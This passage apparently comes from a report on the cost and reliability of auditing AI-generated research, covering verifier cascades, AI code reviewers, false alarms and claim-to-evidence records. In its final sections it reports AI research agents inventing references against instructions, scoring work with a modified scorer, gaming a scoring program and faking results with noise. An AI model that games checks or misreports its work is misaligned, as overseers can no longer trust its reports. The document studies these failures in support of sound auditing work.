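- $N$ (neglectedness) is higher for claims that few people have checked.
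- $I$ (independence) is lower if the checker shares a lab, model or code with the authors or earlier checkers.
- $G$ (marginal gain) is what a check at this depth would add to the evidence.
- $C$ (expected cost) covers time, access, computing and whatever else the person could have done.

The depths form a ladder, which keeps a pile of brief endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit:

| Level | What the person does |
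|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | Notes the topic and audience |
| 1. Comprehension | States the claims, assumptions and limits |
| 2. Claim check | Checks one proof step, citation, figure or assumption |
| 3. Technical audit | Examines a substantial part of the proof, method or statistics |
| 4. Artifact execution | Runs the released code or inspects the data |
| 5. Reproduction | Recreates the results with much the same data and procedure |
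| 6. Independent replication | Tests the finding with new evidence |
| 7. Downstream validation | Uses or extends the result successfully |

Two invented claims from one paper illustrate how the score behaves. The first is the paper's headline gain in accuracy, which someone has already partly checked. The second is a running time in the appendix, which nobody has checked. Checking the accuracy gain requires training a model, which costs $20, while timing the program costs $2.

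| | Headline accuracy | Appendix running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Neglectedness | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Independence | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Marginal gain | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product of the six | 0.091 | 0.081 |
| Expected cost | $20 | $2 |
| Score (× 1,000) | 4.5 | 40 |

The running-time claim scores nine times as high as the headline claim, although the headline claim has 4.5 times its value. If both cost the same to check, the headline claim would score slightly higher. Dividing the score by cost makes sense if the auditor can run many small checks, but it can also fill an audit with trivial ones.

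Nobody has tested the score. Zong and Zhang call it illustrative and want pilot projects to estimate each term and test whether high-ranked checks produce more useful evidence.

How a score combines its estimates matters as much as the estimates themselves. *Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026), a study of simulations used in drug discovery, adds its main terms instead of multiplying them. Its weights, which are also provisional, are 0.45 for impact, 0.30 for uncertainty and 0.25 for risk. It then adjusts the total for relevance, feasibility and cost. If both invented claims have a risk of 0.5, and value stands in for impact, the weighted sums are 0.68 for the headline claim and 0.46 for the running time, a much wider gap than between the earlier scores of 0.091 and 0.081.

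The same study suggests measuring uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a result reproduces. This is highest at 50%, and a result with a 5% chance of reproducing scores the same as one with a 95% chance. That suits someone who wants to learn the most from each check, but an auditor looking for errors would start with the 5% result.

Both scores rank claims one at a time, which ignores the set-up work that all the claims in a project share. An auditor should therefore decide which projects to open before ranking the claims inside them.

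### Using a cheap check to decide what gets an expensive one

A cascade runs a cheap check on every claim and uses the results to select which claims also get an expensive one. FabScore, for example, runs a static check before execution.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the cheap check gives an accurate probability $w$ that a claim is correct, the best policy is to accept claims above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one and send the rest for the expensive check. Suppose accepting a wrong claim costs $20, rejecting a correct one costs $5 and the expensive check costs $1. Accepting a claim then has an expected cost of $20(1-w)$ dollars and rejecting it has one of $5w$ dollars, so the auditor should accept above 95%, reject below 20% and pay for the expensive check in between.

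A cheap check saves money only if it often gives scores near 0 or 100%. If 90% of claims are correct and the check gives every claim a score of 90%, its scores are accurate on average but don't help distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones, so every claim would still go to the expensive check.

Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results arrive. Cases accepted or rejected on the cheap score alone provide no feedback for these adjustments, so the algorithm sends a small random share of them for the expensive check too. On mathematical problems and puzzles, the algorithm was about as reliable as using the expensive check every time, at a significantly lower cost.

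A cascade that skips these random checks can look far better than it is. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had a small model solve maths problems and a second model, the checker, decide which answers to send to a stronger one. They hid the correct answers from both the small model and the checker. In one experiment, which also retrained the small model on the corrections, the error rate based on the checker's own judgements stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

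As checkers on hard problems, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 sent 46% of all answers to the expensive stage, though 39% were wrong. Better solvers also produced errors that were harder to spot. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest solver and 55% of those from one 28 times its size. If the same holds for research, an auditor that worked well on last year's papers may miss more of the errors in this year's.

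The expensive stage may also add little. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cascade that uses a cheap checker to compare claims with retrieved documents and sends 29.9% of the claims to a frontier model. The cascade cost 61 times as much as the cheap checker alone, which implies that each frontier check cost about 200 times as much as a cheap one. Accuracy rose by 0.83 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.36 to 4.86. The cascade accepted fewer unsupported claims (19% instead of 23%), but the difference was only marginally significant. It would cost about 70% less than sending every claim to the frontier model.

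### What more effort buys from an AI code reviewer

An auditor can also pay for a model to think longer. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort and could run its own tests. Each model therefore wrote 270 reviews, and the total bill was $23.30 with Opus, compared with $8.77 with Sonnet and only $1.23 with Haiku.

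| Model and effort | Wrong changes caught | False alarms on correct changes | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 33% | 6% | 4.4¢ |
| Opus, medium | 53% | 6% | 9.5¢ |
| Opus, high | 55% | 6% | 12.0¢ |
| Sonnet, low | 35% | 6% | 2.3¢ |
| Sonnet, medium | 40% | 9% | 2.7¢ |
| Sonnet, high | 51% | 9% | 4.7¢ |
| Haiku, low | 22% | 6% | 0.2¢ |
| Haiku, medium | 36% | 20% | 0.4¢ |
| Haiku, high | 49% | 11% | 0.8¢ |

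Opus got nearly all the benefit from moving to medium effort, which cost 41 cents for each additional wrong change it caught. Moving from medium to high effort cost another $2.30 and led it to catch only one more. Haiku gained much more from high effort, at about five cents for each additional wrong change caught.

Haiku at high effort caught 27 of the 55 wrong changes, and Opus at medium effort caught 29. Haiku's price was about 8% of Opus's. Both caught 22 of the same changes, so using the two together would have caught 34, or 62%, for about ten cents a change. The pair would also raise more false alarms than Opus alone.

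Even the best setting missed 45% of the wrong changes, though some of these misses are debatable. For 32 of the 55, the failing test may demand something that the original request didn't ask for. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. An auditor could be suspicious of changes that pass with such comments, but Shen and colleagues didn't measure how often reviews of correct changes contain similar ones.

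Only the Opus part of the study followed a plan registered in advance, and all the changes came from one software project. Research code may be harder to review because scientific programs often have no test suite and their correct output may be unknown.

### False alarms on scientific code

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Zhaohe Dong, 2026) tested that situation in a series of preregistered studies. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 read 81 defective and 150 correct programs without seeing any tests. Each program was meant to carry out one step of a scientific calculation. Dong counted a program as flagged if any of eight independent readings reported a problem serious enough to block it.

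The auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones. This was partly because the task description opened with the whole research problem, so the auditor sometimes objected that a program solved only one step of it. Dong rewrote the description around the single step, an edit that costs almost nothing. Flags on correct programs fell by nearly half, to 36.0%, but flags on defective programs also fell, to 72.8%.

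Reading each program once instead of eight times also helped by reducing false alarms. With the new description, a single reading flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The seven extra readings raised recall by 11 percentage points and false alarms by 16. Since correct programs usually outnumber defective ones, most of the extra flags would be false.

Some of these false alarms may have been justified. Programs were counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's tests, but a sample of the flags on those programs included real differences between the code and its instructions.

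A companion study shows how ranking claims by suspicion can miss errors. Dong built 74 small sets of code, logs, results and reports, then made a faulty version of each. An ordinary program that compared the files caught all 49 faults where the files disagreed, with no false alarms. It caught none of the other 25, where the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. A ranking based on mismatches between files would put those 25 among the safest. The model auditor caught 23 of them, usually by working out the answer from the code, but it also flagged 12 of the 74 clean sets. In eight of those 12, it had found real mistakes in how Dong prepared the sets.

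### The human cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% can produce many false alarms because it applies to every correct claim. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 papers with 48 claims each, 2% of the claims are bad, and the auditor has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

- There are 48,000 claims, of which 960 are bad and 47,040 are correct.
- The auditor catches 768 bad claims and misses 192.
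- It also flags 2,352 correct claims.

That makes 3,120 flags, about a quarter of which are real. A person who spends ten minutes on each needs 520 hours to check them all, or about 41 minutes per real problem. At $50 an hour, this costs $26 per paper, more than three times what *Spark-to-Paper* spent to generate one.

The next table compares different auditors on the same 1,000 papers. The last three rows use rates measured on code changes and programs, so they show only what the results would be if those rates also held for claims in papers.

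| Auditor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags | Share real | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 5% | 3,120 | 25% | 520 |
| Same recall, fewer false alarms | 80% | 1% | 1,238 | 62% | 206 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 53% | 6% | about 3,190 | 16% | 530 |
| Dong's auditor, one reading | 62% | 20% | about 9,900 | 6% | 1,650 |
| Dong's auditor, eight readings | 73% | 36% | about 17,600 | 4% | 2,940 |

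The share of flags that are real also depends heavily on how many of the papers' claims are bad. If 20% were bad, close to the mismatch rate in the FabScore study, the auditor in the first row would raise 9,600 flags, and 80% of them would be real. A person would need 1,600 hours to check them all, but only 12.5 minutes per real problem. Auditing careful producers therefore takes the most review time per error found.

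Checking only the most consequential claims can reduce the human time an audit takes. If eight of each paper's 48 claims are core claims and the auditor checks only those, the number of flags drops to 520 and the human time to about 87 hours. If errors are spread evenly across claims, the auditor finds 128 bad claims instead of 768, but they are the ones most likely to affect their papers' conclusions.

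A second, automatic check could also screen each flag before a person sees it. If it removed three quarters of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real problems, about 1,320 flags would remain, more than half of them real, and human review time would fall to about 220 hours.

### One-sided verification

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed a second check of this kind, for mathematical proofs, in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. It applies to a stream of AI-generated solutions in which valid ones are rare and only experts can confirm them. An automatic filter should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing no more than a small fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%. The method is "one-sided" because it sets a limit on only one kind of mistake, rejecting valid solutions.

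Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are valid, $t$ the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects and $f$ the share of valid solutions that it wrongly rejects. Experts then have to review an average of

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

solutions for each valid one they find.

The filter has a model look for possible errors in the whole solution, then in its halves and quarters. A validator model then examines each proposed error 16 times, judging each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The filter rejects the solution if the validator confirms any one error often enough.

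Separating the stages helps because judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to research-level problems and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

On one set of competition problems, repeated model votes on whole solutions rejected 38.4% of the invalid ones, the two-stage filter rejected 70.4%, and a version of the filter with a specially trained validator rejected 89.6%. Each method wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. If one solution in 100 were valid (a hypothetical rate), experts would have to review about 65 solutions per valid one after voting, 32 after the filter and 12 after the trained version. On average across all the benchmarks, the filter left 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and the trained version left 57% fewer.

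On another benchmark, the filter used about 187,000 tokens per solution. At the GPT-6 Sol rates given earlier, with no caching, that would cost about $1.20 per solution. The filter would pay for itself if it spared a person one in every seven ten-minute reviews.

These results may be somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues mostly chose the rejection threshold using the same valid solutions they tested it on. They also haven't tested the method on research code, although checking a specific alleged mismatch against a repository seems like a similar task.

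A real error doesn't always matter much. Nie and colleagues ran the filter on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions of all 11 held up after corrections. Ranking by suspicion alone would have put these papers near the top of the queue, even though their errors mattered little to a reader who cared only about the conclusions.

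### Choosing the reviewer

An auditor also has to decide which model should do the checking, and a model's score on a standard test may be a poor guide. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. When the two models reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right, the first raised the number of correct answers to 813 and the second lowered it to 762. The second model corrected slightly more mistakes (98 against 93), but it changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 66 for the first.

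Choosing between reviewers requires verified answers, which cost money. Bui and Mai skip questions on which all the reviewers agree, since those can't change the ranking. They stop once the remaining answers could not put their chosen reviewer more than one percentage point behind the best. On batches of 700 questions, checking in random order took 599 verified answers on average. Simple rules that started with the disagreements took about 240, and a more elaborate rule took 223, so most of the saving comes from skipping agreements, which is easy to do.

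But agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. In another test, a model wrote 48 reports on electricity forecasts in Singapore, and Bui and Mai compared two ways of choosing the figure to publish. The two methods disagreed on five reports. Recalculating those five showed that both figures were wrong every time, so the methods were equally accurate across all 48. Recalculating the other 43 showed that each method was right on only eight reports. An auditor who checked only the reports where the methods disagreed would have missed 35 shared errors.

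### Objections to triage, and a random reserve

To check the most consequential claims first, an auditor has to judge which ones will matter. Within a paper this is fairly easy, because authors usually put the results they consider important in the abstract. Predicting which of 1,000 new papers other people will build on is much harder. Zong and Zhang avoid part of the problem by continuing to collect checks after publication, so a claim's value could rise as more work depends on it. However, an error may already have spread by then.

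Triage can also leave obscure work permanently unchecked. The neglectedness term should counteract this, but only partly, because the score multiplies it by value. If an unknown paper gets a value of 0.02 and a famous one gets 0.9, the unknown paper needs a 45-fold advantage on the other terms combined to catch up.

The most serious objection to this approach is that producers can learn how auditors choose which claims to check. If auditors concentrate on headline numbers, a careless producer can leave errors in supporting tables. A dishonest producer can get past a search for conflicts between files by writing the same false number in all of them. A producer could also submit so many papers that reviewers can't keep up. Zong and Zhang would let any paper into the record without promising expert review, and would mark unexamined papers "no qualified evaluation recorded."

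The best answer to all three objections is to reserve part of the budget for random checks. Even an obscure paper then has some chance of an audit, so no producer can be sure that a bad claim will go unchecked. You et al. recommend expensive checks, such as reproducing the code, on a random subset of accepted papers, and argue that these would deter fragile or fabricated results even if the chance of an audit were low. Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty, as the earlier calculations showed. Random checks also reveal how much the triage rule misses, which can't be measured from the rule's own results.

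Suppose an auditor has the budget for 500 expensive checks and reserves 100 of them for random claims that triage would have skipped. If 2% of the skipped claims are bad, those 100 checks have an 87% chance of finding at least one and would find about two on average. Checking 100 more flagged claims instead might have found up to 25 real errors, at the precision in the example above. The auditor therefore finds perhaps 20 fewer errors but can estimate how many triage misses. A new auditing system with no track record probably needs a larger reserve than one whose blind spots people have already measured.

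## Making the research system supply a record that is cheap to check

Sampling and triage save money by reducing the number of checks. The research system can also make each check cheaper by recording, as it works, which code, run and results file support each claim. An auditor could then follow links from a claim to its evidence instead of working out how the project fits together. This would lower the set-up cost $S$ and the cost per claim $c$ in the formula given earlier, and the producer would pay for the recording.

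Two research systems, XCIENTIST and ScientistOne, already keep such records. Their evaluations cover only how often an audit can reach a verdict and what it finds, and nobody has measured how many hours or tokens the records save an auditor.

### Following a claim through XCIENTIST

XCIENTIST is an automated research system developed mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, describe its three main kinds of record:

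- The evidence graph is a database of methods, baselines and datasets from about 50,000 computer science papers. It stores word-for-word quotations, so an auditor can compare the reason given for a design with what the source paper actually said.
- Component records divide an idea into parts. Each part has a role, a source, known risks and a proposed test, and the code must include a switch that disables it.
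- Validation contracts set out the inputs, permitted folders, required files and finishing conditions for each stage. One agent does the work and another inspects the resulting files, and a written summary doesn't count as proof.

In one study, XCIENTIST designed a memory system that helps a language model answer questions about long conversations. The main claim is that the system achieved an F1 score, which measures agreement with reference answers, of 0.391, compared with 0.306 for an existing system, while using 64.2% fewer tokens per question.

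The design had four components. The most important one sorts retrieved notes into slots for supporting evidence, sources, timing and conflicting information. The main experiment compared the system with all four components off and all four on, using the same questions and the same answering model. The inspecting agent confirmed that it was the right dataset by checking its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can trace the claim roughly like this:

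```
claim       overall F1 rose from 0.306 to 0.391
results     results/standard/
protocol    agent_reports/standard_science_plan.json
component   slotted_evidence_reranker
code        slotted_reranker.py, inside project/
```

The records also limit what the claim can cover. The contract required a test with each of the four components switched off, but matched results weren't available for all of them, so the final claim credits the gain to the whole system rather than to the slots. An auditor without the component list might not have noticed the missing tests.

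### The retrospective audit

Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other research systems on three tasks: the memory system, traffic forecasting and solving heat equations. They checked whether the cited sources supported the idea, whether the code that ran implemented the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. The code can easily depart from the described method. In the traffic study, for example, XCIENTIST was supposed to add a correction to an existing forecasting model, but its first implementation replaced the model.

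For each task and each type of link, the "audit claim drift rate" is

$$\frac{D + U}{N}$$

where $D$ is the number of confirmed mismatches, $U$ the number of unverifiable claims and $N$ the number of claims checked. XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, and the other systems' from 10% to 100%. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons.

The name is a little misleading, because most of the "drift" was claims that the audit couldn't settle. The next table sums the published counts across tasks and links, so a claim that needs several links counts more than once. The last two columns include a second pass, in which GPT-6 Astra used web access to re-examine every unverifiable record.

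| System | Records checked | Mismatches, first pass | Unverifiable, first pass | Mismatches, after second pass | Unverifiable, after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 0.9% | 50.5% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 5.4% | 58.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 5.7% | 41.8% | 18.9% | 5.7% |

On the first pass, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches. On the second pass, about two thirds of the other systems' records that had been marked unverifiable turned out to be supported, so the evidence often existed but was hard to find.

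These counts are the closest thing to a measured saving. About 7% of XCIENTIST's records needed a second look, compared with 50% for the other systems. But XCIENTIST had about three times as many records to check as the other systems did on average, so auditing all of them would take less total work only if a second look took more than about eight times as much work as a first.

The XCIENTIST team did the audit itself, using a language model as the judge and ordinary programs to check quotations and recalculate numbers. People reviewed only 20 selected records and changed six verdicts, five because they found run records or results that the automated audit had lacked. Wang and colleagues describe a "fixed audit budget" but don't give its size or say how many tokens, hours or dollars the audit took. The team also judged each system on its own claims, which differed in content. The results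 suggest that better records make it easier to reach a verdict, but an independent audit could find a smaller difference.

### ScientistOne's tags

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that links claims to evidence as it writes. The system first drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score file, a citation or a component test. A program checks that the tagged sources exist and that the main score is right. After the full text is written, a verifier checks its claims against their sources again. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched their sources, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms.

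ScientistOne removes the tags from the finished paper, so an outside auditor would need the tagged draft to benefit from them.

The team also audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems, without relying on the tags. The main score was reproducible in all 12 ScientistOne papers where the team could test it, compared with 5 to 11 out of 12 for the other systems. None of ScientistOne's 337 references was invented, and its description of the method matched the code in 14 of 15 papers. Like the XCIENTIST team, Meng and colleagues were auditing their own system and don't report what the audit cost.

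Their results suggest that a program needs to enforce the record-keeping. DeepScientist, one of the other systems, tells its agent to look up references in scholarly databases. The agent didn't look any up there in any of its 15 runs, and 42 of its 201 references were invented.

Poor records also made re-execution harder. Five of the 15 programs from another system, AutoResearchClaw, crashed because they needed helper files that weren't submitted. XCIENTIST scans its projects for outside dependencies and repairs the code if it finds any, which should save an auditor some set-up work.

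### A common format, and a test of its value

Without a shared format, an auditor of many research systems would have to learn how each one organises its records. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Ordinary logs list model calls and tool uses in order, while this format gives every draft, dataset, experiment log and claim its own identifier. A claim's record lists its evidence, the value taken from that evidence and the result of each check.

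Suppose an agent writes that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain. The claim's record would link to the relevant row of the log, and a checking program would add the verdict "unsupported" and both numbers. A reviewer could then ask for all unsupported claims instead of reading thousands of log entries.

The checking rule still affects which errors are caught. In another of their examples, a draft gives 87.4 where the log has 84.7. ScientistOne's verifier would miss this error because it allows a 5% difference between a number and its source.

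Yin and colleagues suggest giving reviewers generated papers with and without these traces, then measuring how long they take to find unsupported claims, whether they agree on what went wrong, and how much they have to reconstruct for themselves. The comparison group would get the best existing records, so that the traces don't look better only because the alternative was poor. This experiment is needed to estimate how much work the traces save, but the team hasn't run it.

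### What the records cost the producer

The only measured overhead comes from EviBound, a much simpler system. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) tested it on eight small tasks, such as loading a dataset or training a model on part of one. Before a task starts, EviBound checks that the plan specifies the evidence needed to prove success. Afterwards, it queries MLflow, a widely used experiment tracker, to confirm that the run finished and the required files exist. These checks added about 8.3% to execution.

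If record-keeping added 8.3% to the cost of producing a paper, it would add 67 cents per paper for *Spark-to-Paper* and about $93 for FARS. With an auditor's time at $50 an hour, the records would recover that cost if they saved 48 seconds of auditing per paper for *Spark-to-Paper* or nearly two hours for FARS.

However, the producer pays for records on every paper, while only audited papers produce savings. If auditors check 2% of papers, the records have to save 50 times as much per audit as they would if every paper were audited. That is about 40 minutes for a *Spark-to-Paper* manuscript and 93 hours for a FARS paper. Saving 93 hours is unrealistic. Saving 40 minutes is possible in a thorough audit, though an entire review with a FactReview report takes less time than that.

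The records are easier to justify if a machine audits every paper. An audit like the STAI-X repeats, which used about 25 million tokens, would cost between $5 and $50 at GPT-6 Sol's input prices. Saving about 13% of those tokens at the lower price, or just over 1% at the higher one, would cover the 67 cents.

More thorough records probably cost more than 8.3%. XCIENTIST's contract for the four-component memory system requires at least six versions of the experiment (all components on, all off, and each one off in turn), whereas a simple comparison needs two. Good research may need those tests anyway, but they can be expensive if each one involves training a model. Yin and colleagues suggest keeping the cost down by giving most files only an identifier and a hash, and recording detailed links only for selected claims. The author checklists at STAI-X also shifted work to the producer, but people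 had to fill them in.

### When the producer writes its own receipts

The main objection is that the records come from the system under audit. Even the agents that inspect XCIENTIST's work are part of it. In the audit, one of XCIENTIST's claims attributed two findings to an earlier paper, but the only evidence on file was XCIENTIST's own summary of that paper. The auditors could see where the wording came from, but they couldn't tell whether the paper supported it.

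Hashes help with one part of this problem. If a producer gives an outsider the hash of a results file, the outsider can later tell whether the file has changed. To protect a whole log, the producer can chain the hashes:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$th log entry, $H$ is the hash function, and each hash $h_i$ depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. But a producer who holds the only copy can rewrite the log and recompute the chain, so an outsider has to keep the latest hash. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the outsider saved that hash, and the entries could have been false from the start.

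A hash of the code also doesn't prove that the code produced the results. In one case from the XCIENTIST audit, the auditors had matching copies of a program and their hashes, but nothing that tied the reported runs to that version. In another, they recovered records of the runs that included hashes of the code, so they could settle the claim.

Independent logging provides stronger evidence because, when a conference or computing provider runs the experiment and keeps the log, an auditor can confirm which code ran, when it ran and what it produced. EviBound's checks confirm less. Chen considers them tamper-resistant because an agent can't invent a run identifier without logging a run, but a program can log any number. The Agents4Science script that added random noise to a fixed 0.85 could have passed them with a genuine identifier and a complete set of files. Independent logs still omit anything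 the producer runs elsewhere, such as 50 failed attempts before the official one.

Re-running a few randomly chosen claims tests whether the code produces the recorded results, provided that the producer has already handed over the files or their hashes. The auditor should also use an independent copy of the scoring program. Meng and colleagues did this and found that AutoResearchClaw had scored some of its work with a modified version of the program.

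A failed rerun doesn't prove that a record is false. One AI-Scientist-v2 program scored 26.26 during the original research but 22.34 when Meng and colleagues reran it, because a setting in their test environment switched off the program's tuning step. The original score was real, but an auditor would have to investigate the difference to learn this.

### Accurate records of bad experiments

Even if every file is genuine and every number reproducible, the experiment may not support the claim. XCIENTIST claimed that one part of its heat-equation model was essential because disabling it made the results far worse. The records showed that the experiment had left that part in place untrained, so it was still feeding bad predictions into the final answer. The drop in performance was real, but it didn't show how the model would perform without that part.

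One of ScientistOne's programs got a better score by rearranging data in a way that the task's scoring program failed to detect. Rerunning the program reproduced the score, because the scorer missed the rearrangement again. Meng and colleagues had five model judges look for this kind of cheating, but only one flagged the program, so they counted it as clean.

Part of the gain in XCIENTIST's memory result may be luck, because the main claim uses the highest score from 12 versions tested on the same questions, with F1 scores from 0.286 to 0.391. A fresh set of questions would give a fairer estimate. The validation contract may make this worse, because its checks included a minimum improvement over the baseline. An agent could run the experiment properly and still fail the check, which encourages it to keep trying until something passes. The record includes the scores of all 12 versions, so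 an auditor can at least see this problem.

Some claims about software can be checked without trusting the producer. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* describes a $50 automated research run that built a fast database that sometimes lost updates. Its speed measurements could be accurate without revealing the fault. The paper proposes writing precise rules for what the database must do, then requiring a proof that the code follows them. An auditor could check the proof by machine, whoever wrote it.

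The auditor would still have to check that the rules cover everything users need. Databases suit this approach because operations such as reading and writing a value have exact definitions. A claim that one model forecasts traffic better than another depends on data and measurements, so someone still has to judge whether the experiment was a fair test.
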